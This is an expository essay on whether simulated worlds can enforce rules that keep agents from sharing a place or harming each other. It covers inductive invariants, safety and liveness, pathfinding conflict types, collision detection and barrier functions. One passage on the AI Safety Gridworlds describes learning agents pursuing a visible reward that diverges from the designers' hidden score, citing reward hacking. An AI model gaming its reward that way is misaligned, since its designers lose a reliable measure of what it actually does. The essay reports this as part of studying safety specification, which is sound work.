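# Simulated worlds whose rules stop agents from harming each other or occupying the same place: can such rules be specified and enforced?

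## Rules built into a world and rules learned by its agents

A simulated world is a computer program that keeps a record of an imaginary place and updates it step by step. Its agents, which can be programs or people, each observe part of the world and choose what to do next. Researchers use simulated worlds to train and test learning systems, companies run them as games, engineers try out robots in them, and a few writers have proposed raising AI systems inside them.

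The programmer of a simulated world can make an event impossible by leaving it out of the program, whatever the agents want or have learned. Two rules seem suited to this approach: no two agents may be in the same place at the same time, and no agent may harm another. The first is fairly routine to program. Ruling out harm is much harder. A good part of the difficulty comes before any programming, when somebody has to define what counts as harm.

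### The corridor world

A very small example can show most of the problems. Two rooms, each three cells by three, stand side by side, joined by a corridor one cell wide and three cells long. The only food lies on the middle cell of the right-hand room (F on the map) and never runs out. Two agents, A and B, each have an energy level between 0 and 10, which falls by one at every step. An agent that ends a step on the food cell goes back to 10, and an agent at 0 can no longer move. At each step an agent asks to move one cell north, south, east or west, or to wait.

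```
###########
#...###...#
#..A.B..F.#
#...###...#
###########
```

The state of this world is all the data the program has to store, namely the positions and energies of A and B. With the map's columns numbered 1 to 9 from the left, A stands in column 3 with, say, energy 7, and B stands in the corridor in column 5 with energy 4. The transition function is the part of the simulator that takes the current state and the agents' actions and returns the next state. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes algorithms in general in nearly the same terms, as a set of states, a set of correct initial states and a relation that gives the possible next states. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, also uses states, actions and a transition function, but the learner usually does not know the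 function, whereas the designer of a simulated world wrote it.

Suppose A asks to go east and B asks to go west, both into column 4. A transition function that moved every agent wherever it asked to go would put both of them there. A stricter function lets an agent move only if its target cell was empty at the start of the step and the other agent did not ask for the same cell; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Under the stricter function, neither agent moves and each loses a point of energy, so the next state has A in column 3 with 6 energy and B in column 5 with 3. If both keep making the same requests, B runs out of energy three steps later and stays in the corridor permanently, which also blocks A from the food.

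In words, the two rules of the corridor world are these:

- A and B never occupy the same cell at the same step. (The term for breaking this rule is co-location, which in continuous space also covers bodies that overlap.)
- Neither agent harms the other.

### Four places to put a rule

The co-location rule can go into the program at four points, and they do not give the same guarantee.

The most thorough way to keep two agents out of the same cell is to store the world in a format that cannot represent it. If the program keeps one slot per cell, and the slot can hold A, B or nothing, then no state can have both agents in one cell. *DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe and colleagues, 2020) describes a grid-world engine of this type, written for multi-agent research. A position in it consists of x, y and a layer, and each position holds at most one piece. A change to a piece's state fails if it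 would put the piece in a position that another piece already holds. This kind of format keeps agents out of each other's cells despite mistakes elsewhere in the code, but whether both agents survive depends on how the program handles a write to an occupied slot. A careless program might overwrite the slot and delete the agent that was there.

A looser format, which stores one position for A and another for B, can represent both agents in the same place. The rule then has to go into the transition function, as in the worked step above, so that no transition leads to a state that breaks it. This works against any agent, since agents affect the world only by choosing actions. It requires that the world start in a good state and that all code that moves an agent follow the rule, including easily overlooked code such as that which puts an agent back on the map after a restart.

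Sometimes the designer cannot change the transition function, because someone else wrote the simulator or because the "world" is a real room with a robot in it. The next best option is a filter between the agent and the world. *Guardian* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines such a filter as a yes-or-no test g(s, a) on a state and an action, and the agent may choose only actions that pass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, put such a check around a robot controlled by a language model. Before the robot's base moves, the software measures the distance to nearby obstacles again and shortens or blocks the move if needed. The model cannot skip this check. Wang and colleagues contrast this with software agents, for which permission rules state what the agent should do and an operating-system sandbox limits what it can do. No sandbox can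 contain a physical action, so the software has to check a robot's action before the motion starts.

A filter guarantees the rule only if every action passes through it, some permitted action always remains, and its predictions are right. In the corridor world, whether A may step into column 4 depends on what B does in the same step, so a filter that checks only A's choice must either block the move or risk breaking the rule. More elaborate filters, known as shields, check several steps ahead. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), strict filters usually need an accurate model and an optimisation problem that always has a solution, and are usually somewhat more cautious than necessary.

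All three arrangements are meant to impose a hard constraint, a rule that no sequence of actions can break because the world, together with any filter in front of it, has no transition that breaks it. The remaining option is to leave the world permissive and change the agents instead. Usually this means a soft constraint, a rule that agents can break but are penalized for breaking, for example through their reward. Training with the penalty produces learned avoidance, a tendency not to do something that the agent still could do. The main advantage of soft methods, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is that nobody has to supply a model of the world, because the agent learns about safety from experience. That experience includes violations, however. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) contrasts this with constraints that apply at every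 step, which are meant to prevent every collision, even during learning.

The rarer a collision is, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose A values the food at 10 points and a shortcut to it leads to co-location once in a hundred tries. A penalty of 500 reduces A's score by 5 points on average, so A still gains by taking the shortcut. The penalty has to exceed 1,000 to deter A, or 10,000 if the collision is ten times rarer. *SARC* (2026), which proposes to govern AI agents through their architecture, argues that a finite penalty cannot in general preserve both the original objective and the hard rule, and that as the penalty grows without limit the reward signal becomes numerically unusable for learning.

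One exception is convex optimisation, where a large enough finite penalty gives exactly the solution of the hard-constrained problem, whenever that problem has one (*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026). But this result is for a controller that fully solves its optimisation problem, which a learning agent does not do, and a grid with walls is not convex. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that when zero violations are required, existing training methods either violate the constraint or give up nearly all performance on the task. The paper proposes a replacement for these methods, so its criticism of them should be discounted somewhat. However, its proof that the replacement converges to zero violations covers only an idealised version of the algorithm in finite worlds.

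*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) uses the label "probabilistic" for the level between guaranteeing safety and encouraging it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical version, in which the world must stay within a safe set of states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.001, a simulator can meet this requirement and still average up to ten episodes with a violation in every 10,000. That may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but it is weaker than a guarantee that no violation can occur.

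### Proving that a rule holds

An invariant is a statement that is true of the starting state and every state reachable from it. "A and B are in different cells" should be an invariant of the corridor world, but a million steps without a collision would not prove that it is, because the next step might cause one.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, gave a two-part method for proving that a statement stays true throughout every run of a program in which several processes run at once. One first proves that the statement is true at the start, then that any step taken while it is true leaves it true. His example was a buffer with room for b messages, which one process fills and another empties. He proved that the number of messages never falls below 0 or rises above b, without going through the possible runs one by one. Current work, such as *Simplifying Safety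 Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026), calls the two parts initiation and consecution, and calls a statement that passes both an inductive invariant.

A short proof shows that A and B never occupy the same cell in the corridor world, whatever their goals or intelligence. They start in different rooms. If they are in different cells before a step, they are still in different cells after it, whichever actions they choose. When neither moves, they stay apart. When only one moves, it enters a cell that was empty at the start of the step, and the other agent has stayed where it was. When both move, they enter different cells, because the transition function rejects both requests if they are for the same cell.

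Sometimes a true statement fails the second part. Suppose that the program, for speed, also keeps a map of which cells are free and checks moves against it. If A and B are apart but the map wrongly marks B's cell as free, A can be on top of B one step later. The world never reaches such a state if the program updates the map correctly, but the proof still has to deal with it. *CIll* (2026), a paper on finding such proofs with language models, uses the standard term for such a state, a counterexample to induction. The remedy is to prove the stronger statement that A and B are in different cells and the map agrees with their positions. *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), on a protocol for peer-to-peer networks, observes that an inductive invariant typically joins several statements, none of them strong enough alone.

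In a small world, a computer can visit every reachable state instead of relying on a proof by hand. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) gives a search procedure that takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, and returns the path to a bad state if it finds one. The corridor world has 21 cells and 11 energy levels, so two agents have at most 53,361 joint states, which a laptop can search in seconds. Each further agent multiplies this maximum by 231, so ten agents have up to about 4 × 10²³ states. That is too many for any computer to visit, but the proof by hand hardly changes.

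### Safety is cheap without liveness

Lamport's 1977 paper also introduced the distinction between safety properties, which state that something bad does not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defined the distinction formally. If a run of the program breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair it. A liveness property, such as "B eventually eats", can always be satisfied by some continuation, whatever has happened so far.

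Suppose the designer of the corridor world installs a transition function that always returns the current state, whatever the agents ask for. The world then never leaves its starting state, so every statement about single states that was true at the start stays true forever, and no agents collide. The RWTH Aachen lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* explain that liveness properties are needed because doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property.

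The claim holds for rules about single states but not for every safety property. Alpern and Schneider mention the rule that some value must differ in any two successive states. A frozen world breaks this rule at once, and the rule is a safety property on their definition, though not on Lamport's, which disregards repeated states. Deadlines are another exception. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), a newsletter essay, classes them as safety properties, and "B eats within twenty steps" fails in a world where nothing moves. Deadlines are useful to a designer because a test can catch a missed one, whereas no test can catch a violation of an "eventually" rule, since a simulation only ever runs for finitely many steps.

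Real programs rarely freeze outright. Baier and Katoen discuss a standard method that prevents two processes from using a shared resource at the same time but can let one enter repeatedly while the other waits forever. In the corridor world, A could shuttle between the rooms indefinitely while B stands aside, without breaking the co-location rule.

Other requirements can't be checked by looking at one state at a time. "A cash machine pays out only after a correct PIN" is a safety property that depends on earlier events, and Baier and Katoen use it to show that not every safety property is an invariant. Lamport notes in his retrospective that extra variables solve this. If the program stores whether a correct PIN has been entered, the rule becomes a statement about the current state. "B can always get to the food if it tries" is harder to handle because it concerns runs that might have happened.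 Computer Things gives a similar example, that it must always be possible to switch off one's phone, as a requirement that can't be expressed as a combination of safety and liveness properties.

### Specification and enforcement

The statement "agents in this world cannot share a place" contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the specification, the exact statement of what the rule forbids, matches what the designer meant. The second is that enforcement, the means of upholding the rule, prevents anything in the world from ever breaking it as stated.

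In Lab2D, Beattie and colleagues allow only one piece per position, but a position includes a layer, so pieces on different layers can share the same x and y coordinates. The engine triggers a "contact" event when they do. Designers want this overlap when apples are on one layer and players on another. But if each player has its own layer, players can walk through one another without breaking the engine's rule.

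*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, separates the questions for rewards in a similar way. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers actually want. The paper calls a difference between the two a specification problem. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes one world in which a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box into a corner is irreversible and lowers the hidden score, but it doesn't change the visible reward. Another world has an island surrounded by water. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), the visible reward there equals the hidden score. The agent may still walk into the water even though the designers have specified the reward correctly.

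A hard constraint eliminates the second kind of failure but can make the first worse. If A stands on the food cell of the corridor world and waits, its energy stays at 10. The co-location rule prevents B from entering the cell, and B's energy falls to 0 within ten steps. The proof of the co-location rule still holds for this run. Whether A has broken the harm rule depends on the definition of harm, which the designer has not yet supplied.

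## Keeping two agents out of the same cell

Agents on a grid can get in each other's way in several ways, and a designer has to decide which of them to forbid. The usual terms come from multi-agent pathfinding, the study of how to route many agents across a map without collisions. Papers in that field assumed different rules and often left them unstated, so Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, proposed a common set of definitions. They treat the map as a graph, in which each cell is a vertex and an edge joins each pair of neighbouring cells. If π_i[x] is the cell of agent i at step x, the conflicts are these:

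- Vertex conflict: π_i[x] = π_j[x]. Agents i and j are in the same cell at the same step.
- Edge conflict: π_i[x] = π_j[x] and π_i[x+1] = π_j[x+1]. The two agents make the same move together.
- Following conflict: π_i[x+1] = π_j[x]. Agent i enters a cell where agent j was one step earlier.
- Cycle conflict: several agents form a ring, and each moves into the cell where the next one was.
- Swapping conflict: π_i[x+1] = π_j[x] and π_j[x+1] = π_i[x]. The two agents trade places in one step.

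Banning vertex conflicts also rules out edge conflicts, because two agents that make the same move together must have started in the same cell. Banning following conflicts rules out both cycles and swaps. Banning cycles also rules out swaps, since a swap is a cycle of two agents.

However, a ban on vertex conflicts still allows two agents to swap cells. If A in column 4 of the corridor trades places with B in column 5, they are in different cells both before and after the step. The co-location rule as worded permits this, although two solid bodies could not pass each other in a corridor one cell wide.

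All the classical work known to Stern and colleagues bans vertex conflicts, but the rules on other conflicts vary. Most search-based planners ban swaps and allow following. Work that treats the agents as pebbles on a graph bans both, and some work in which agents hand over payloads even allows swaps. Many papers, including *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026), use "edge conflict" to mean a swap.

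The corridor world's transition function lets an agent move only into a cell that was empty at the start of the step. This rule bans following, so it also prevents swaps, but it makes queues slow. If ten agents stand in a line and all want to go east, only the front one can move in the first step, and the last one cannot move until the tenth.

### Resolving simultaneous moves

The rule against sharing a cell applies to where agents are after a step, so testing whether the target cell is empty before the step is not enough. If A and B are on either side of the empty column 4 and both ask to move into it, both requests pass and the agents land there together.

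One remedy is to move the agents one at a time. The sample code in Abmarl's *GridWorld Simulation Framework*, the manual of a toolkit for grid simulations, carries out each agent's move before checking the next, so no agent can enter a cell that another has just taken. But the agent that comes first in the list wins every contested cell, and a queue advances together only if the list starts with the front agent.

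To treat agents equally and still let queues advance, the program has to allow an agent into a cell that another is about to leave. It then needs to handle the case where the other agent fails to get away. This procedure does so for any number of agents:

1. Give every agent a target. This is the cell it asked for, or its current cell if it asked to wait or to walk into a wall.
2. Find every cell that is the target of two or more agents. Cancel the move of each agent heading there from another cell, and make its current cell its new target.
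3. If step 2 cancelled any move, repeat it. Otherwise, move all agents to their targets at once.

For example, the corridor world could have a third agent, C. A is in column 3 and asks for column 4, B is in column 4 and asks for column 5, and C is in column 6 and also asks for column 5.

| Round | A's target | B's target | C's target | Contested column | Moves cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
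| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | B's and C's |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | A's |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | none | none |

All three agents stay where they are. A program that stopped after one round would have put A in the same cell as B, because A's move depended on B leaving. If C had requested to wait, no two agents would have requested the same column, and A and B would both have moved east.

With n agents, the procedure ends within n rounds, including the last one, which finds nothing to cancel. Cancelled moves are never restored, and each earlier round cancels at least one. If some agent is waiting at the start, there are at most n − 1 moves to cancel. If every agent is trying to move, any contested cell has at least two agents heading for it from elsewhere, so if the first round cancels anything, it cancels at least two moves and leaves at most n − 2 for later rounds. In both cases, at most n − 1 rounds cancel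 something. A queue behind a waiting agent can take all n rounds, because each round cancels only the move of the next agent in line.

The procedure also leaves at most one agent in each cell. Suppose two agents ended with the same target. If either were moving there from another cell, the last round would have cancelled its move, but the last round cancelled nothing. So both must be staying put, which contradicts the assumption that all agents started the step in different cells. By induction, if no two agents share a cell at the start, none ever will.

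This proof does not rule out swaps. If A and B ask for each other's cells, each target has only one claimant, so the procedure allows both moves. To ban swaps, a designer has to add a check before the first round that cancels both moves of any such pair. One check is enough because the later rounds only turn moves into waits, which cannot create a swap. The procedure also allows four agents to rotate around a two-by-two block of cells. That may be fine for abstract tokens, but round bodies wider than about 0.7 of a cell would overlap halfway through the rotation if they moved at constant speed.

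### The safe default, and other ways into a cell

The proof depends on agents always being able to wait without breaking the rule. An agent that loses its move stays in the cell it occupied at the start of the step, and the procedure keeps every other agent out of that cell.

Some worlds have no action that keeps an agent in place. Abmarl, for example, offers agents that drift. A drifting agent that chooses "no change" keeps moving in the direction it faces until something blocks it, and so does one that attempts an impossible turn. A cancelled move can therefore become a different move, so a program can't assume that the agent will stay where it is. The simulator can still hold a drifting agent in place, but a filter for a vehicle that cannot stop at once has to look several steps ahead.

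Walking is only one of the ways in which an agent can come to occupy a cell. Every other transition that places or enlarges an agent has to preserve the rule too, and each needs its own fallback:

| Transition | What the agent claims | Fallback if another agent claims it too |
|---|---|---|
| Teleporting | one distant cell | stay in the old cell |
| Spawning, or returning after a restart | one cell | remain off the map and try again later |
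| Copying an agent | a second cell, for the copy | make no copy |
| Growing | its old cells and some new ones | keep the old size |

All of these can go through the same rounds as ordinary moves, because the proof does not depend on targets being neighbouring cells. It requires only that different agents' fallbacks do not overlap, which is true if each agent falls back on what it already held. Removing an agent never breaks the rule against sharing a cell.

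The practical difficulty is making all code use the procedure. In Abmarl, the grid has a function that places an agent in a cell only if the cell is available to it. But according to the manual, the toolkit's components can also access the grid's internal data directly, though using the grid's own functions is safer. A component that writes to the data directly bypasses the availability check.

### How existing simulators apply the rule

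Abmarl lets the designer declare which types of agent may share a cell. Each type has a number, and a table lists which types it can overlap with. In the manual's example, type 1 can overlap with type 2, and type 3 can overlap with type 2 and with other agents of type 3. Walls and food also count as agents, so a designer might let a forager stand on food but not in a wall. If there is no table, no two agents can share a cell. This is a sensible default because the strict rule applies even if the designer forgets about overlap.

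*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid simulator and benchmark for pathfinding methods, many of them learned. Agents choose their actions independently, and the simulator then carries them out simultaneously. It replaces any action that would make an agent hit a wall, enter a contested cell or cross an edge at the same time as another agent with waiting. A designer can also choose a variant in which one agent enters the contested cell and the others wait. The proof above still holds with this tie-break, although the procedure may need one more round.

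Although no collision ever takes place in POGEMA, the benchmark counts the attempts. It gives each method a coordination score:

Coordination = 1 − (attempted collisions) / (number of agents × number of steps)

In tests where each agent had one goal, the largest runs on the random and maze maps had 64 agents and lasted up to 128 steps, or up to 8,192 actions. A method that scored 0.95 on a full run of that size would have attempted about 410 collisions. MAMBA and VDN, two general methods for training groups of agents, attempted the most collisions in these tests. DCC, a learned pathfinder whose agents communicate, attempted the fewest, which Skrynnik and colleagues attribute to the communication. In a second set of tests, agents received a new goal each time they reached one, and runs on the same maps lasted 256 steps. MAMBA again scored lowest, and two methods that switch between planning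 and a learned policy scored highest.

These counts include attempts to walk into walls, so they don't measure only attempted collisions between agents. They show that a world can enforce the rule perfectly even when agents keep trying to break it. POGEMA's standard reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, so an agent that attempts a collision loses only a step.

### Gromov's Link Condition

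Burns and Tang (2022), in *Detecting danger in gridworlds using Gromov's Link Condition*, look for potential collisions in the geometry of a world's states. They draw a point for each arrangement of agents on the grid, and a line between two arrangements if one agent's step into a neighbouring empty cell turns one into the other. When two agents can move independently, the four possible outcomes form the corners of a square, which they fill in. Three independent moves give a solid cube, and so on in higher dimensions. The resulting object is called a state complex. Burns and Tang's own addition is a second type of filled square, whose corners are the four arrangements a single agent produces by walking around an otherwise empty two-by-two block of cells. They call this walk a dance.

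Gromov's Link Condition is a standard test of whether such an object has non-positive curvature, meaning that it nowhere curves like the surface of a ball. The condition holds at a point if, whenever all the faces needed for a cube's corner meet there, the solid cube is present too.

It fails, for example, when agent P is at (0, 0) and agent Q is at (2, 1), a knight's move apart in chess, with empty floor around them. P can step to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and Q can step to (1, 1). Any two of these three moves are compatible, so all three squares exist. But the solid cube is missing, because P's two moves together take P to (1, 1), where Q may be. If Q is at (2, 2) instead, a two-step bishop's move away, each agent's dance can take it to (1, 1), and the missing piece is a four-dimensional cube.

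The theorem covers grids that contain agents but no movable objects. In such grids, testing the condition at a state only requires looking for missing cubes of three and four dimensions. If the condition fails at a state, some pair of agents in it is a knight's move or a two-step bishop's move apart.

Having two agents a knight's move apart does not always lead to a failure. In a three-by-three room, Burns and Tang found no failure in any of the 36 arrangements of seven agents, even though every arrangement has two agents a knight's move apart. With only two empty cells, no agent has room to dance.

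The condition also does not detect the simplest collision. If A and B are alone in the corridor with one empty cell between them, both can step into it. They are not a knight's or bishop's move apart, so by the theorem the condition holds. The complex records this conflict as a missing square, not as curvature. The paper's abstract therefore goes further than the theorem when it places the failures exactly where dangerous states occur. So does OIST's *Enter the Gridworld*, an article from the Okinawa institute where Burns did his doctorate, which describes an exact match with potential collisions.

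Burns and Tang's result is best read as being about foresight. Every pair of single moves can look compatible even when the moves are incompatible in combination, and on these grids an agent needs to see only four moves away to notice. This could help a filter that checks moves before they reach a world that permits collisions, but a simulator that resolves moves by the procedure above does not need it.

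### Deadlock

Suppose A is in column 4 and asks to move east, while B is in column 5 and asks to move west. The ban on swaps cancels both moves, and it will cancel them at every later step unless an agent changes its request. This is a deadlock, in which each agent is waiting for another to move. In a livelock, the agents keep moving but get nowhere, like two people in a hallway who repeatedly step aside in the same direction.

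Results from POGEMA suggest that getting stuck is common. In one set of tests, two to four agents had to cooperate on maps of five by five cells. A central planner called LaCAM brought all agents to their goals every time. DCC did so in 74% of cases, and five general learning methods did so in 35% to 51%. Some of these failures may have been due to poor navigation rather than agents blocking each other. The simulator kept agents apart in every run, but this was not enough to get them all to their goals.

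Some maps make the task impossible. *Push and Rotate*, by de Wilde, ter Mors and Witteveen, gives a condition that goes back to work by Kornhauser in 1984. It applies to two areas joined by a narrow passage, where each area would stay connected if any one cell were removed. If the whole map has *m* empty cells and the passage has more than *m* − 2 cells, agents on different sides can never trade places.

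The corridor has three cells, so this happens when four or fewer of the map's 21 cells are empty, which means there are 17 or more agents. With only two agents, A and B can always trade places, because one can back into a room and let the other pass. Their deadlock comes from their behaviour, and the co-location rule cannot correct it. De Wilde and colleagues give a procedure that finds a solution whenever one exists, provided that at least two cells are empty, but it plans all the agents' moves centrally.

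### Getting every agent to its goal

*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) presents a lighter method, PIBT, that plans one step at a time. Each agent has a goal and a priority, and agents choose their next cells in order of priority, preferring cells closer to their goals. Suppose A chooses a cell where a lower-priority agent, B, is standing. B then chooses next, temporarily inheriting A's priority so that it can make other agents move too. B may not stay where it is or swap places with A. A keeps its choice if B finds a cell to move to, and otherwise tries its next-best cell.

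An agent's priority also changes over time, rising with every step until the agent reaches its goal and then dropping. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) explains that this rule eventually gives the highest priority to any agent that has not yet arrived, which matters because the agent with the highest priority can always advance on a suitable map.

A map is suitable if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop that does not cross itself. When agent A tries to enter the next cell on a loop, the agents ahead of it can each shift one cell forward. The last of them moves into an empty cell or, if the loop is full, into the cell that A is leaving. Okumura and colleagues prove that on such maps every agent reaches its goal in finite time, however many agents there are. With this method, an ordinary laptop needed at most five seconds to route 1,000 agents on a map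 of 43,151 cells.

The guarantee does not cover the corridor world, because no loop passes through the corridor. Suppose nine agents fill the right-hand room and A stands in column 6 with the highest priority, trying to get in. None of them can make space, so A takes its second choice and stays in column 6, blocking the only exit. It keeps the highest priority because it never arrives, so it never moves. A could solve this by retreating to the left-hand room and letting others out, but PIBT does not find that solution.

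A designer can avoid this by making the corridor two cells wide or adding a second corridor between the rooms. Every pair of neighbouring cells would then lie on a loop, and the guarantee would apply. The transition function would also have to change, because PIBT relies on agents following each other into cells as they become free, which the corridor world's original function doesn't allow.

PIBT would also help B when A sits on the food. A's priority drops once it reaches its goal, so B can eventually push it off. However, PIBT guarantees only that each agent reaches its goal at some point, not that all agents are at their goals at the same time or that B eats before its energy runs out.

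The guarantee also assumes that agents move aside when pushed. Warehouse robots do so because one company programs them all. Agents with their own aims might refuse, and the simulator would then have to move them against their requests, a much greater intervention than making them wait.

Tao and colleagues recently tried to preserve such guarantees for robots that have to turn before they can drive in a new direction. PIBT assumes that an agent leaves its cell as soon as it accepts a move, but a robot that first has to turn stays there for at least one more step, which can cause deadlocks and livelocks. Their version of PIBT detects certain patterns of mutual blocking and makes one robot give way, and it uses the history of pushes to break up repetitive ones. The evidence for these repairs is experimental, with high success rates for up to 1,000 agents. The paper also cites Real-Time LaCAM,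 a 2025 planner that searches over the joint positions of all agents and continues its search from one step to the next. It is still guaranteed to find a solution whenever one exists, but, like *Push and Rotate*, it does not let individual agents choose their moves.

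## Keeping bodies apart in continuous space

Physics simulators advance time in short steps, and the simplest ones check for overlaps only at the end of each step. Bodies in continuous space can therefore pass through each other undetected during a step, much like agents that swap cells on a grid.

Suppose A and B are discs of radius 0.1 m that head straight at each other with a combined speed of 30 m/s. They overlap whenever their centres are less than 0.2 m apart, which lasts for 0.4 m of A's travel relative to B. But A travels 0.5 m relative to B in a step of 1/60 s. If the centres are 0.25 m apart at the end of one step, they are 0.25 m apart again at the end of the next, with A on the other side of B, and checks at the end of each step find no overlap. Programmers call this tunnelling. If the starting distance is random, these two discs pass through each other undetected one time in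 five.

Shorter steps catch more collisions, but at any step length some glancing collisions are brief enough to be missed. At 120 steps per second the discs move only 0.25 m per step, so a check will always catch a head-on collision. But if their paths are 0.19 m apart, the discs overlap for only about 0.12 m of travel, so the overlap can begin and end between two checks.

### Contact forces and path checks

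Many simulators allow some overlap. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, lets bodies sink into each other slightly and then pushes them apart. *Computation*, a chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, defends this as realistic because all physical materials deform a little. Allowing overlap also makes the computation much easier, because MuJoCo's model leads to convex problems, while the usual model of hard contact with friction leads to NP-hard ones, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

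Developers of such engines try to keep overlap small. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which presents a competing engine, drops stacks of simple shapes onto a flat box and records the depth of every contact over 1,000 steps. With suitable settings, its contacts are no deeper than those of MuJoCo's version for graphics processors. Contact forces therefore make the co-location rule a soft constraint, because an agent that pushes harder sinks in further. They also can't prevent overlap when the simulator fails to detect a collision.

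Continuous collision detection deals with tunnelling by checking the path between two positions as well as the positions themselves. For the discs above, starting with their centres 0.25 m apart, it would find that they touch after 1/600 s, a tenth of the way through the step, and the simulator can then stop them at that point.

Whether this amounts to a guarantee depends on which bodies the simulator checks. Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional games, can compute the time of first impact, but according to its FAQ for version 3.1, it has no continuous collision between moving shapes. A game designer can mark a fast body as a "bullet" to give it extra checks. According to a comment in the code, reproduced in Odin's *package vendor:box2d*, these checks can still fail if both bodies are fast. A rule against co-location has to cover that case. The failure occurs when a bullet ends a step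 right next to another body, which then moves over it. The engine doesn't catch this because it ignores overlaps that exist at the start of a check, which could otherwise freeze bodies in place.

Rounding errors are another source of missed collisions. *Time of Impact Dataset for Continuous Collision Detection* (2021) calls an algorithm conservative if it never misses a collision, although it may report some that don't happen. A hard constraint needs a conservative algorithm, because a false alarm only shortens a movement. *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection* (2020) tested existing algorithms on cases from simulators and on difficult cases built by hand. Most missed some collisions, and only three approaches missed none. The benchmark includes difficult cases on purpose, so its results don't indicate how often an ordinary simulation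 would miss a collision.

### Incremental Potential Contact

Li, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Potential Contact*, combine a repulsive force with path checks so that bodies never intersect. Their simulator finds the bodies' next positions by searching for those that minimise an energy, which accounts for momentum and elasticity. They add a term for every pair of surface elements (corners, edges and triangles) that could collide:

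b(d) = −(d − d̂)² ln(d/d̂) if 0 < d < d̂, and b(d) = 0 if d ≥ d̂

Here d is the distance between the two elements and d̂ is a threshold that the user sets. The term has no effect beyond the threshold and grows without limit as the distance approaches zero.

This term alone would not be enough, because the energy is finite again on the far side of an obstacle and the search could jump across. So before each move, the program computes how far the bodies can go without touching and limits the move to that distance. It then shortens the move until it lowers the energy. The bodies are apart at the start and no move makes them touch, so they stay apart, by the same kind of induction that works on a grid. The method can't start from bodies that already touch, because their energy would be infinite.

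Li and colleagues tested for tunnelling by firing an elastic ball 0.1 m across at a board 0.02 m thick, using time steps of 0.02 s. At the highest of three speeds, 1,000 m/s, the ball would travel 20 m in one step, but it bounced off the board at all three speeds.

The guarantee applies to the algorithm, so a program that implements it can still fail through arithmetic errors. Li and colleagues used ordinary floating-point collision checks with safety margins, because a version with exact arithmetic was about 30 times slower. They used the exact version to recheck every step of three demanding simulations and found no intersections. This is good evidence about those three runs, but it doesn't prove that the faster checks never fail.

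The method is also slow. Simulating six seconds of twisting rods, with about 2,500 mesh points and steps of 0.01 s, took 229 seconds on a four-core processor. Researchers who train robots often want to run thousands of simulations at once. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026), simulators on graphics processors favour algorithms that do regular, independent work for each contact. This is probably one reason training worlds still allow some overlap.

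Ferguson, Li and colleagues (2021) extended the method to rigid bodies and claim to have built the first rigid-body simulator that guarantees no interpenetration. However, the repulsion can distort the physics. *Orientation-aware Incremental Potential Contact* (Huang, Paik and colleagues) shows a block with rounded corners that deforms with nothing touching it, because neighbouring parts of its finely meshed surface are within the threshold distance and repel each other.

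### Barrier functions

Even a perfect contact solver lets A run into B at 30 m/s, as long as they don't overlap. A designer who also wants to prevent the impact has to intervene earlier, in what the agents choose to do. Barrier functions are a way to do this. (Li and colleagues call their repulsion term a barrier too, but it pushes on bodies and doesn't restrict choices.)

Let p1 and p2 be the positions of the agents' centres and D the smallest distance allowed between them. The barrier function is

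h = |p1 − p2|² − D²

which is non-negative exactly when the agents are far enough apart. If the agents choose their velocities u1 and u2 directly, h changes at the rate dh/dt = 2(p1 − p2)·(u1 − u2). The filter permits only velocities that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The smaller h is, the more slowly it may fall, and when h is 0 it may not fall at all.

The condition keeps dh/dt + γh at or above zero. The rate of change of e^(γt)h is e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh), so e^(γt)h never falls below its starting value h(0), and therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). If the agents start far enough apart, h(0) ≥ 0, so h never becomes negative and the agents remain far enough apart.

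For example, let the centres be 1 m apart, with D = 0.5 m and γ = 1 per second. Then h = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the agents approach head-on at a combined speed c, then dh/dt = −2c, so the condition requires 2c ≤ 0.75 and c can be at most 0.375 m/s. The limit falls as they get closer, and a larger γ raises it:

| Distance between centres | h | Fastest approach, γ = 1 | Fastest approach, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
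| 1.0 m | 0.75 | 0.375 m/s | 3.75 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.39 | 0.24 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.11 | 0.09 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

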